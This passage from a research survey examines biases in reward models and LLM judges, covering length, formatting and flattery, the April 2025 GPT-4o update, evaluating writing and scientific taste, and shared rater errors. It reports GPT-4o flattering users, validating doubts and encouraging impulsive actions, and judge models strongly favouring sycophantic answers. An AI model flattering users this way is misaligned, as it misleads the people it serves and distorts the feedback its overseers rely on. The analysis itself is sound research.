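Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per feature, both increases could be chance, and so could the improvement for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to over-correction, since the reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. The constructed pairs make this likely because the feature is always in the losing answer, so they train the model to penalize lists and include no example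 of a harmless one.

Even the improvement for jargon may come mostly from the reward models favouring jargon less often, rather than from learning when it is appropriate. A model that favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, chosen at random, would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs. If it favoured jargon in only 21.7%, the rate after retraining, it would disagree on about 34%. This 15-point fall is close to the 17-point fall in the experiment, so a general dislike of jargon would explain most of the improvement.

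For length and sycophancy, the human votes may be too inconsistent for any evaluator to match. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing between two options by coin toss would average 75% on this scale. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, though the comparison is rough because they could also declare a tie. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters for vagueness were the researchers themselves.

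The researchers also retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, leaving out structure and sycophancy. Miscalibration fell by similar amounts (3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points), and the average score on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. These judges, which were not retrained, showed the strongest preference for flattery.

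### Ordinary feedback and its effect on each bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on whether ordinary preference pairs, rather than specially constructed ones, reduce the same biases. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs with human labels and covers twelve biases. For seven of them, a Gemini model adds a surface feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then discards pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer is better. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

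The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The 18 evaluators tested include the two Skywork reward models compared earlier, which share a Llama base, but one trained on about 80,000 pairs and the other on about 26 million.

| Feature added to the worse answer | Older Skywork model (v0.2) | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
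| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Confident tone | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Specific-sounding detail | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Emotional tone | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Flattery or agreement | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Citations of authority | 6.6% | 3.6% |

The newer model, trained on more and better-labelled pairs, had a lower flip rate for every feature except flattery. The rate for formatting fell most in absolute terms but was still the highest of the newer model's seven rates in the table. Some of the remaining flips probably don't reflect bias, since rewriting an answer also corrects some wrong verdicts. Across all the biases that apply to reward models, the changes to answers lowered accuracy by a net 9 points for the older model and 1.5 for the newer one.

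The judges varied more. Added length reversed 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 73.8% of Auto-J's, an older model trained specifically for judging. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, ranged from 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reward models cannot have this bias because they score each answer separately.

Zhou and colleagues then trained evaluators against the biases. GPT-4o wrote extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors and had a chosen surface feature. For biases such as position, the researchers changed the presentation instead. The training cut the sensitivity rate of a Qwen2.5-7B judge from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the bias data cut it to 20.7%, so ordinary feedback accounts for about 6 of the 16 points. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 33.3% after ordinary training and 12.2% with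 the full method. Adding the bias data without changing the loss gave 14.4%. These rates combine all the biases, so it is unclear whether sensitivity to flattery fell as much as sensitivity to formatting.

After the training, the evaluators were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, a sign of over-correction that the sensitivity rate cannot measure.

| Evaluator after bias training | Original pairs | Altered pairs |
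|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 77.2% | 83.7% |

An evaluator that ignored surface features should do about equally well on the altered and unaltered pairs. Higher accuracy on the altered pairs suggests that these evaluators learned to treat polish as a sign of a bad answer. The rewriting and filtering may also have made the altered pairs easier. Adding the same polish to the better answer would show which explanation is right, but JudgeBiasBench adds it only to the worse one.

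With one bias pair for every four ordinary pairs, the judge's sensitivity rate was 10.8%. Quadrupling the bias data to match the number of ordinary pairs brought no further gain, and the rate was 11.9%. The judge's score also fell from 79.7% to 75.2% on RewardBench, and from 60.7% to 53.2% on RMB, another general test of evaluators. Even the smaller amount of bias data lowered scores on four general tests by between 0.7 and 3.7 points, compared with training on none.

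### Instructions as a substitute for training

Many developers use a commercial judge model they cannot retrain, so they try to reduce its biases with better instructions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine such strategies on five judges in tests run between April and June 2025. Most of the bias tests use pairs that should tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it prefers the other version, so zero means no bias.

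The combined strategy in the table prompts the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria. It also runs every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and records a tie if the two verdicts differ.

| Judge | Markdown formatting, plain prompt | Longer answer, plain prompt | Longer answer, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
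| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Formatting was the largest bias for four of the five judges on most kinds of question, though Llama's preference for length was slightly larger. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the formatting pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, but they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Every judge except GPT-4o preferred the formatted version in 73% to 97% of cases. The judges' preference for formatting was strong for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists may help a reader, and weak for creative writing.

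Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers, but its score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. One of the paper's summary claims is that all the judges shared this preference, but its own measurements contradict this. None of the judges simply disliked long answers. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated version of it at least 88% of the time.

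The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But it also shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers, including the two that had shown no clear preference for length. Surface features alone predict about two thirds of MT-Bench votes, so some of the new agreement could come from judges and human voters both preferring longer answers. Agreement alone could therefore make the strategy look more successful than it was. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no strategy reduced the length bias of every judge.

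Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order may matter more when the answers differ and the choice is close, as in Zhou and colleagues' test. Running each comparison in both orders detects verdicts that change with the order, but turns them into ties. This lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

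Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, is harder to measure because a model's own answers may be better. In 50 comparisons between Gemini and Claude answers, Soumik found that the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. The answers were written independently, so differences in quality could have hidden a bias or looked like one. A convincing test would need pairs that independent experts consider equally good. Neither of the two retraining experiments covered self-preference, so they do not show whether feedback reduces it.

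### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery has already caused problems outside the laboratory. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

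The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

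The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which suggested that they liked it. If people reward agreement when they rate answers for training, they will probably also reward it in such a trial, and a larger trial would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

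OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't report the effect of each change separately. It also says the model's memory of earlier conversations may have made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the shift came from the ratings.

### Are the raters to blame?

Prolific, a company that sells access to human raters and the data they produce, argues in *The State of HUMAINE* that people judge better than this episode suggests. The paper draws on about 50,000 votes in which people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models and chose a winner. The more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering 2.49 times as often as a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering.

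In Prolific's comparisons, which held each model's general strength constant, longer answers were slightly less likely to win. Each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96, compared with 1.28 for substance and 1.12 for sycophancy. In an otherwise even contest, one standard deviation more sycophancy raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

Without the adjustment for model strength, the factor for sycophancy is 1.33. Prolific therefore warns that a reward model trained on all the votes combined would learn an exaggerated reward for flattery. Prolific oddly attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be flattering, but if flattering models usually lost, the unadjusted figure should be lower than the adjusted one.

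The 2.49 to 1 ratio is also less reassuring than it sounds. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided by surface appeal rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026, while the lead of substance over surface shrank from about 10 points to 6. If these figures describe the same two kinds of contest, the ratio has dropped from about 2.5 to 1.7, and the two kinds together make up less than a quarter of all votes. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more contests for surface appeal to decide. Language models assigned the scores for substance and flattery, and they may themselves count polish as substance. Prolific also has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are valuable.

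Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their raters favoured padding and technical language less than the reward models did, which supports Prolific's main point about length and jargon. But they recruited most of those raters through Prolific, so the two findings may partly reflect the same pool of people. For length and jargon, much of the problem seems to come from what reward models learn from the votes, whereas for flattery some of it comes from the votes themselves.

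### Which of these biases are refinable

Feedback can refine how reward models judge jargon and vagueness. Training on 750 constructed pairs for jargon and 1,000 for vagueness brought their choices closer to people's. Formatting bias can be reduced too, and it more than halved between the two Skywork models without pairs built to punish lists. That route was far more expensive but safer, because the constructed pairs made reward models choose lists less often than people do.

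Length bias is hard to remove from reward models, and attempts to correct it can reverse it. Fein and colleagues found length bias in every reward model they tested, but its direction varied. Some models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity scored short wrong answers above correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar results from Bu and colleagues, who tried balancing the lengths of answers in the training pairs and, separately, having the reward model score length apart from quality. Both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

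A single bonus or penalty for length cannot suit every request, since a recipe needs all its steps and a yes-or-no question needs one word. To learn when length helps, an evaluator needs examples of padded answers losing to concise ones and complete answers beating incomplete ones. Soumik's padded and truncated answers provide a small set of these, but so far they have served only as a test. Critiques that explain why the longer answer won could also help, but checklists can reintroduce the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who studied training with lists of criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of them.

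The evidence of improvement is weakest for flattery. The newer Skywork model was as sensitive to it as the older one, and retraining on constructed pairs did not bring reward models closer to human choices. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports reducing the influence of a sycophantic phrase planted in part of the training data. But an evaluator that learns to discount a planted phrase may still fail to recognise other forms of agreement, which depend on what the user believes. On present evidence, flattery persists when feedback comes from the people being flattered, because they rate it highly. Labels from third parties who check whether the user was right might work better, and an experiment could compare the two kinds of feedback on the same conversations.

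## Judging writing and research ideas, where no answer is correct

Two ghost stories can both be free of mistakes and still differ greatly in quality. In the essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that some people judge such differences better than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel, and one notices a hint of leather and the other of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls this sensitivity to small ingredients delicacy, and he says that critics sharpen it by practising on one art and comparing many works. He adds that they also need good sense and freedom from prejudice, and that the joint verdict of such critics sets the standard of taste.

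Most of these qualities have a counterpart in an evaluator. Practice corresponds to training on many works of one kind, and preference pairs supply the comparisons. Delicacy is the ability to distinguish works that differ only slightly, and an evaluator without prejudice would ignore length and polish. If Hume is right, an evaluator that learns from good critics should increasingly agree with them about works it has never seen, so poor taste would be a failure that training can correct. But Hume did not expect all disagreement to disappear. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. An evaluator will keep making errors about such preferences unless it has information about whose taste it is predicting.

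No correct answer exists against which to check a judgement of a poem, so researchers have compared evaluators' judgements with the votes of trained readers and with how a work was received after publication.

### Stories, poems and speeches

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a test first released in October 2025. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts from 51 kinds of writing, including fantasy stories, slogans, eulogies and film reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request, so that an evaluator could not succeed by spotting errors.

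Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the remaining texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (original and good enough to publish). The test included a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. The average difference was 1.3 points in English and 1.4 in Chinese, so most pairs are not close in quality. A typical English pair contains a publishable text and a predictable or formulaic one.

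When only two of three annotators have to agree, the third may disagree. If each annotator independently picked the better text 80% of the time, the majority would be right in 90% of cases, and a new annotator would match the majority in 74%. The paper doesn't report how often a new annotator matches the majority, so it is unclear how well a good human judge would do.

| Evaluator | Output | English | Chinese |
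|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | assessment, then verdict | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | assessment, then verdict | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 7B | assessment, then verdict | 81.8% | 73.3% |

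The four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The three generative reward models averaged 64.6%. The paper's abstract contrasts 52.7% with 81.8%, but the higher figure is the best model's result in English alone. Averaging both groups the same way reduces the generative models' advantage from 29 points to 12.

The score-only models are also a weak sample. AceMath's developers built it to score mathematics, and the two Skywork models are from the older generation, which was trained on far less data than Skywork-Reward-V2. AceMath and the larger Skywork model have identical English results in seven of the eight broad genres, which suggests a copying error. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is too high to be luck, since the standard error on 1,200 pairs is about 1.4 points. The results show that several reward models judge writing badly, but not that a single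 score cannot capture writing quality.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style may require explicit reasoning, but their figures give this mixed support. The two smaller RM-R1 models are the same size and both reason before judging, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so the base model or its earlier training must matter a lot. The 14 general language models they also tested as judges averaged 53.9%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not, scored 68.7%.

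Length may explain part of the best model's success. The pairs were meant to be similar in length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the difference. An evaluator that favoured longer texts would have had an advantage. Scoring a baseline that always chooses the longer text would help test this.

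Accuracy also varied by genre. The best model was right on 86.4% of the Chinese fiction pairs but only 56.1% of the Chinese promotional ones. The largest differences are less reliable. In Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and the larger Skywork model 81.8%, apparently two and nine correct verdicts out of 11. Guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about once in 15 attempts.

Newer judges have done only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, one of them in two modes, on 526 texts from WritingPreferenceBench. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64% and averaged 58%. Adding a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 52.7% to 57.2% but helped none of the others. The strongest models of 2026 were not tested, so these results do not show how well the best current judges perform.

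Much of the error came from unstable verdicts. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the same position both times in 62% of pairs, which means that it contradicted itself. A judge that contradicts itself is right in one order and wrong in the other, so those pairs contribute an accuracy of exactly 50%. If a is its accuracy on the remaining 38%, its overall score of 58.4% implies

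0.62 × 50% + 0.38 × a = 58.4%, so a ≈ 72%

Kimi K2.6 contradicted itself in only 10.6% of pairs, but by the same calculation it was right on just 57% of the others. The two models have similar overall scores for different reasons. When DeepSeek was unsure, its verdict depended on the order of the pair, while Kimi's verdicts were consistent but often differed from the annotators'. DeepSeek's 72% may overstate its accuracy, because the pairs on which it was consistent were probably the easier ones.

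### Papers that other researchers cite

Neither of these studies varied the amount of feedback, so they don't show whether more of it would improve poor taste in writing. Far more labels are available in science. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, cite Hume's idea of a joint verdict and treat citations as the research community's version of it. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited one as better if its lead was at least eight citations and at least 30% of its own citation count. This produced 720,341 training pairs.

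Their evaluator, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It is a generative reward model trained with a reward for each correct prediction. The main test, on papers published up to 2024, used pairs with a wider citation gap (at least 32 citations, and at least half of the more-cited paper's total). In every test, a prediction counted only if it was right with the two papers shown in either order, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

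| Test | Qwen3-4B, before and after training | Qwen3-30B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published up to 2024 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 71.1% → 77.9% | 79.9% → 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 51.8% → 60.6% | 64.4% → 70.9% |
| Biology, absent from the training data | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

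On the main test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, slightly below the trained 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so training can improve citation prediction over the range tested. For the smallest models, much of the gain came from learning to ignore the order within each pair. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and its starting score was so far below 25% that it must have mostly been choosing by position or failing to give a usable answer.

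The gain on later papers is unlikely to come from memory. Each model improved by about 12 points on papers that appeared between September and December 2025, after both Qwen3 models were released. Transfer to new fields was weaker. In physics, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points when trained on computer science pairs alone and 16.8 when the training included physics. Some of what makes a paper successful seems to be common to both fields, but more than half of the improvement depended on wider training. The biology test had only 160 pairs, so its gain of 5.6 points represents nine pairs.

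### Attention or merit

Citations are a questionable measure of quality. Researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable or its author is famous, because they need a reference for a standard method, or because they want to criticise it. An evaluator trained on citations might learn what attracts attention without learning anything about merit.

Tong and colleagues tested whether the author's fame or the popularity of a broad topic could explain the improvement. They withheld the authors' names from the evaluator. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and appeared in the same quarter and subfield. Another used 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics. The Qwen3 models still gained between 8.3 and 11.8 points, so neither factor can account for all of the improvement.

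They then compared the trained models with two other measures of a paper's reception. One was the average score from reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The other was the Altmetric score, which tracks mentions of a paper in the news, on social media, in patents and in policy documents.

| Which paper did better on | Qwen3-4B, before and after training | Qwen3-30B, before and after training |
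|---|---|---|
| ICLR review scores | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Altmetric attention scores | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

Of the two measures, review scores are closer to merit, because reviewers assess the work itself, usually before it has collected many citations. But the ICLR pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so an evaluator can do well on them by recognising very weak papers. The gain on Altmetric was nearly as large, and Tong and colleagues say that this score measures attention, not scientific quality.

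Training on citations therefore improved the prediction of both attention and expert approval, as would happen if the two usually go together. Suppose they favour the same paper in 80 pairs out of 100. An evaluator that judged papers only by attention would agree with the experts on those 80 and disagree on the other 20, so only those 20 could be used to tell what it had learned. The decisive test would use pairs in which the paper with better reviews received fewer citations, but Tong and colleagues report no such test.

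The evaluator's reasoning looks more like a forecast than a review. In one published example, it favours a training algorithm over a method of generating data, partly because of citation momentum and how quickly practice changes in the field. This is sensible, since it was instructed to pick the paper with more citations, not the better paper. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, at most 19 months after publication, so a paper that its field takes ten years to appreciate would count as the worse one. Hume relied on qualified critics and on works that had pleased readers for centuries, whereas these labels combine the citation choices of everyone who publishes and can reflect a very short period.

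### When raters want opposite things

Pooling votes makes sense if raters share a standard and differ only through random error. When their standards conflict, the pooled score may not reflect any rater's judgement. For example, two groups of magazine editors might compare plain stories with ornate ones. Group A chooses the plain story 90% of the time, and group B chooses the ornate one 90% of the time. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the best-fitting gap between the plain and ornate stories' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the plain story wins.

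| Source of the labels | Plain story wins | Best-fitting gap (plain minus ornate) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Group B only | 10% | −2.20 |
| Half from each group | 50% | 0 |
| 70% from A, 30% from B | 66% | 0.66 |

With equal groups, the reward model gives the two stories the same score, although every editor has a strong view about them. With a 70–30 split in favour of group A, it always picks the plain story. It matches 90% of group A's labels, 10% of group B's and 66% overall, while a separate model for each group would match 90% overall. A million more labels in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the gap between the two scores, which is 0.66, so the failure persists under this kind of feedback.

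An editor's group is an example of hidden context, which is information that affects the labels but never reaches the evaluator. Hidden context can also include a rater's age, profession, native language or reason for reading.

A distributional model predicts a range of scores instead of one. For the editors, it might predict that 70% would put the gap at 2.20 and 30% at −2.20. This distinguishes a story that half the readers love and half hate from one that everyone finds acceptable, which a single average score cannot do. But anonymous votes on one pair of stories cannot establish such a split, because the plain story would also get 66% of the votes if every editor chose it about two times out of three. To detect a split, the developer needs several labels from each editor. Even then, knowing that readers are divided is not enough to decide which story to give a particular reader.

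An individual model tries to answer that question. It can keep a common description of the works and let each person weigh it differently. Suppose two research proposals score as follows on a scale from 0 to 3: proposal A has 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, and proposal B has 1 for novelty and 3 for generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.8 and generality a weight of 0.3 prefers A:

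0.8 × (3 − 1) + 0.3 × (1 − 3) = 1.0

A colleague with the opposite weights gets −1.0 and prefers B, though they both assess each proposal the same way. Averaging their weights gives a difference of zero, the same uninformative tie that the equal groups of editors produced.

### The taste of individual researchers

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator of this kind for quantum computing research. A language model scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A population model turns the scores into a typical preference. The system then adjusts the weights to fit one researcher's choices and adds rules for cases that fixed weights cannot capture.

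Seven researchers each compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and 10 more for testing. If a researcher would reverse one choice in ten, the 15 training comparisons contain at most about 8 bits of information, only a little more than one bit for each criterion.

Fan and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it was right in both orders, and gave more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. On this measure, their method scored 69.3%. The best of the other personalisation methods scored 64.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% when given only the 15 choices in its prompt.

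Most of that advantage came from the population model, which scored 68.0% without learning individual tastes. Adjusting its weights for each researcher changed the score to 67.9%, and only the added rules raised it, to 69.3%. The test had 70 comparisons, so the 1.3-point gain from personal feedback is worth about one comparison. The choice of starting model mattered more. When Fan and colleagues replaced their population model with Scientific Judge and kept the personal training the same, the score fell to 64.4%.

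Personal feedback helped more in a version that used GPT-5.4 mini and had a weaker population model. This version scored 53.8% before any feedback, 58.0% after ten comparisons, 64.8% after 13 and 61.3% after 15. The scores trend upwards, but with so few test pairs, the unevenness may be due to chance.

The researchers' tastes did differ. Two of the seven made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no common ranking could satisfy both. The full method predicted more of these conflicting choices than adjusted weights alone did. In a separate trial, 20 researchers explored proposals ranked either by the personal system or by a language model with their history in its prompt. When the rankings differed and one proposal drew more engagement, it was the personal system's choice 68% of the time.

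In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used far more feedback from fewer people. Two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each rater's labels for 320 requests and tested all five reward models on the other 80. The table shows how well the reward models predicted the students' preferences.

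| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Accuracy on PhD 1's preferences | Accuracy on PhD 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The same student | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other student | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A student's own ratings worked best, but the other student's were only 1.9 and 5.3 points behind, so the two apparently shared most of their standards. Ratings from language models were much poorer substitutes, and Haiku's were worse than guessing for PhD 2. Part of this gap may exist because the students gave each idea one overall rating, while the language models added up seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The reward models trained on the language models' ratings also received a literature review that the students' reward models did not.

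In both studies, an evaluator could learn a good deal from what researchers have in common. Personal labels added less, and mattered most where two people wanted different things. Seven quantum researchers and two students are too few to show how much scientists in general have in common, and people in one specialism may agree more than most.

### What the text leaves out

Some people doubt that a model can acquire taste from text. A potter judges a bowl partly by knowing how clay behaves. A novelist can tell which scenes took work and which relied on a formula, and a scientist who reads a proposal remembers experiments that failed. Readers bring their own grief and humour to a story. Written verdicts record only the outcome of such experience. On this argument, no number of labels can give an evaluator trained on text the experience that taste depends on.

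Even if the argument is right that having taste requires experience, predicting taste may not. Hume's two drinkers had to taste the wine to judge it. Someone who had never drunk wine, but had read thousands of their tasting notes alongside chemical analyses of the barrels, might still learn to predict what they would say about the next one. An evaluator's success therefore depends on whether the text and the labels contain enough traces of the experience.

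If it left none, evaluators would do little better than guess on unseen works, however much feedback they received. Scientific Judge contradicts this for research papers, since its predictions kept improving even though it read only titles and abstracts. The best result on WritingPreferenceBench suggests the same for fiction and poetry, subject to the reservation about length.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of missing information more directly. Their evaluator judges a proposal before anyone has done the research. During training, a second model revised the evaluator's written rules using both the proposals and what happened later, including results, citations and follow-up work, but it could not pass on the outcomes themselves. With GPT-5.4 mini, the evaluator predicted 56.7% of population preferences without revision, 53.3% when the second model saw only the proposals, and 66.7%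 when it also saw the later evidence. Knowing the outcomes apparently helped the second model find signs of promise that were already visible in the proposals. The evidence is thin, because the percentages imply a test of about 30 pairs, and a panel of language models supplied the reference preferences.

The evidence better fits a more modest version of the argument, in which the text omits some of what a person's choice depends on and the evaluator keeps making errors about that part. A researcher may reject an excellent proposal because she lacks the equipment or her funding ends in a year. Fan and colleagues' evaluator is given none of this information. A developer could easily add a researcher's past papers, skills and resources to the prompt and test whether accuracy improves with the same 15 comparisons. An improvement would show that the evaluator had lacked context rather than taste.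 The same test would help explain why the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on StackExchange votes stopped improving on subjective preferences, whatever their size.

Writers could test an evaluator's judgement of craft by planting a known flaw in a finished work. A poet, for example, could replace one line of a poem with a deliberately weaker one of the same length and metre, and record the change. An evaluator sensitive to small differences in quality would prefer the original and identify the altered line. Training evaluators on increasing numbers of these pairs, and testing them on poems by other writers, would show whether feedback from people who practise an art can teach an evaluator to notice what they notice.

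## Errors that the people giving feedback share

Suppose that one answer to a medical question recommends a harmful dose in the middle of a well-written paragraph. Each rater has a 60% chance of overlooking the dose and preferring that answer to a plainer, correct one. A developer who distrusts single raters might go by the majority vote of a panel. If the raters decide independently, the panel picks the harmful answer this often:

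| Raters on the panel | Panel is wrong if 60% of raters overlook the dose | Panel is wrong if 40% overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If fewer than half of the raters make the mistake, their errors cancel out as random labelling errors do, but if more than half make it, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The Marquis de Condorcet worked this out for juries in 1785. Training on the individual labels doesn't avoid the problem, because the reward model still learns to score the harmful answer higher.

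Developers often check label quality by measuring how often raters agree, but agreement can't reveal a shared error. Two raters agree with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, whether 95% of raters overlook an error or 95% notice it.

### What raters value and what they believe

An evaluator could correct its raters if something in its training showed which of their choices were mistakes. The argument that labels cannot show this has four premises:

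1. Training gives the evaluator the answers and the raters' choices, and no other information about the raters.
2. A rater's choice depends both on what the rater values and on what the rater believes about the answers.
3. Different combinations of values and beliefs can produce exactly the same choices.
4. In some of these combinations the raters picked the answer that serves their values, and in others they were fooled.

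If all four are true, no number of labels can determine whether the evaluator should copy the raters or correct them, because the data fit several explanations equally well (an identification problem).

Take two answers that differ only in that one includes an impressive statistic, and suppose 70% of raters prefer it. On the Bradley-Terry model the gap in score is 0.85. Let t be the value that raters place on a true statistic, f the value they place on a false one, and q the probability they give to this one being true. The labels determine only the average:

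q × t + (1 − q) × f = 0.85

| Explanation | q | t | f | If the statistic is false, the answer containing it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like statistics, true or false | any | 0.85 | 0.85 | better by 0.85 |
| Raters want true statistics and trust this one | 0.9 | 1.5 | −5 | worse by 5 |

Both explanations predict 70% of the votes, and a million more votes would fit both just as well.

A developer can get round the first premise by changing what the raters know. Once the raters have looked up the statistic and found it false, q is zero and their choices depend on f alone. If they then switch answers, they had been fooled, but if they keep their original preference, they like statistics for their own sake. This would help explain why Liu, Zeng and colleagues gained so much more from annotators who had to search the web than from those who saw only the conversation.

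The test assumes that people's choices after checking express their values better than their choices before. Few would dispute this when the check exposes a false statistic, but the labels alone can't justify the assumption. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) that people's choices can't reveal both their values and their way of choosing without further assumptions.

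### Raters who see only part of the work

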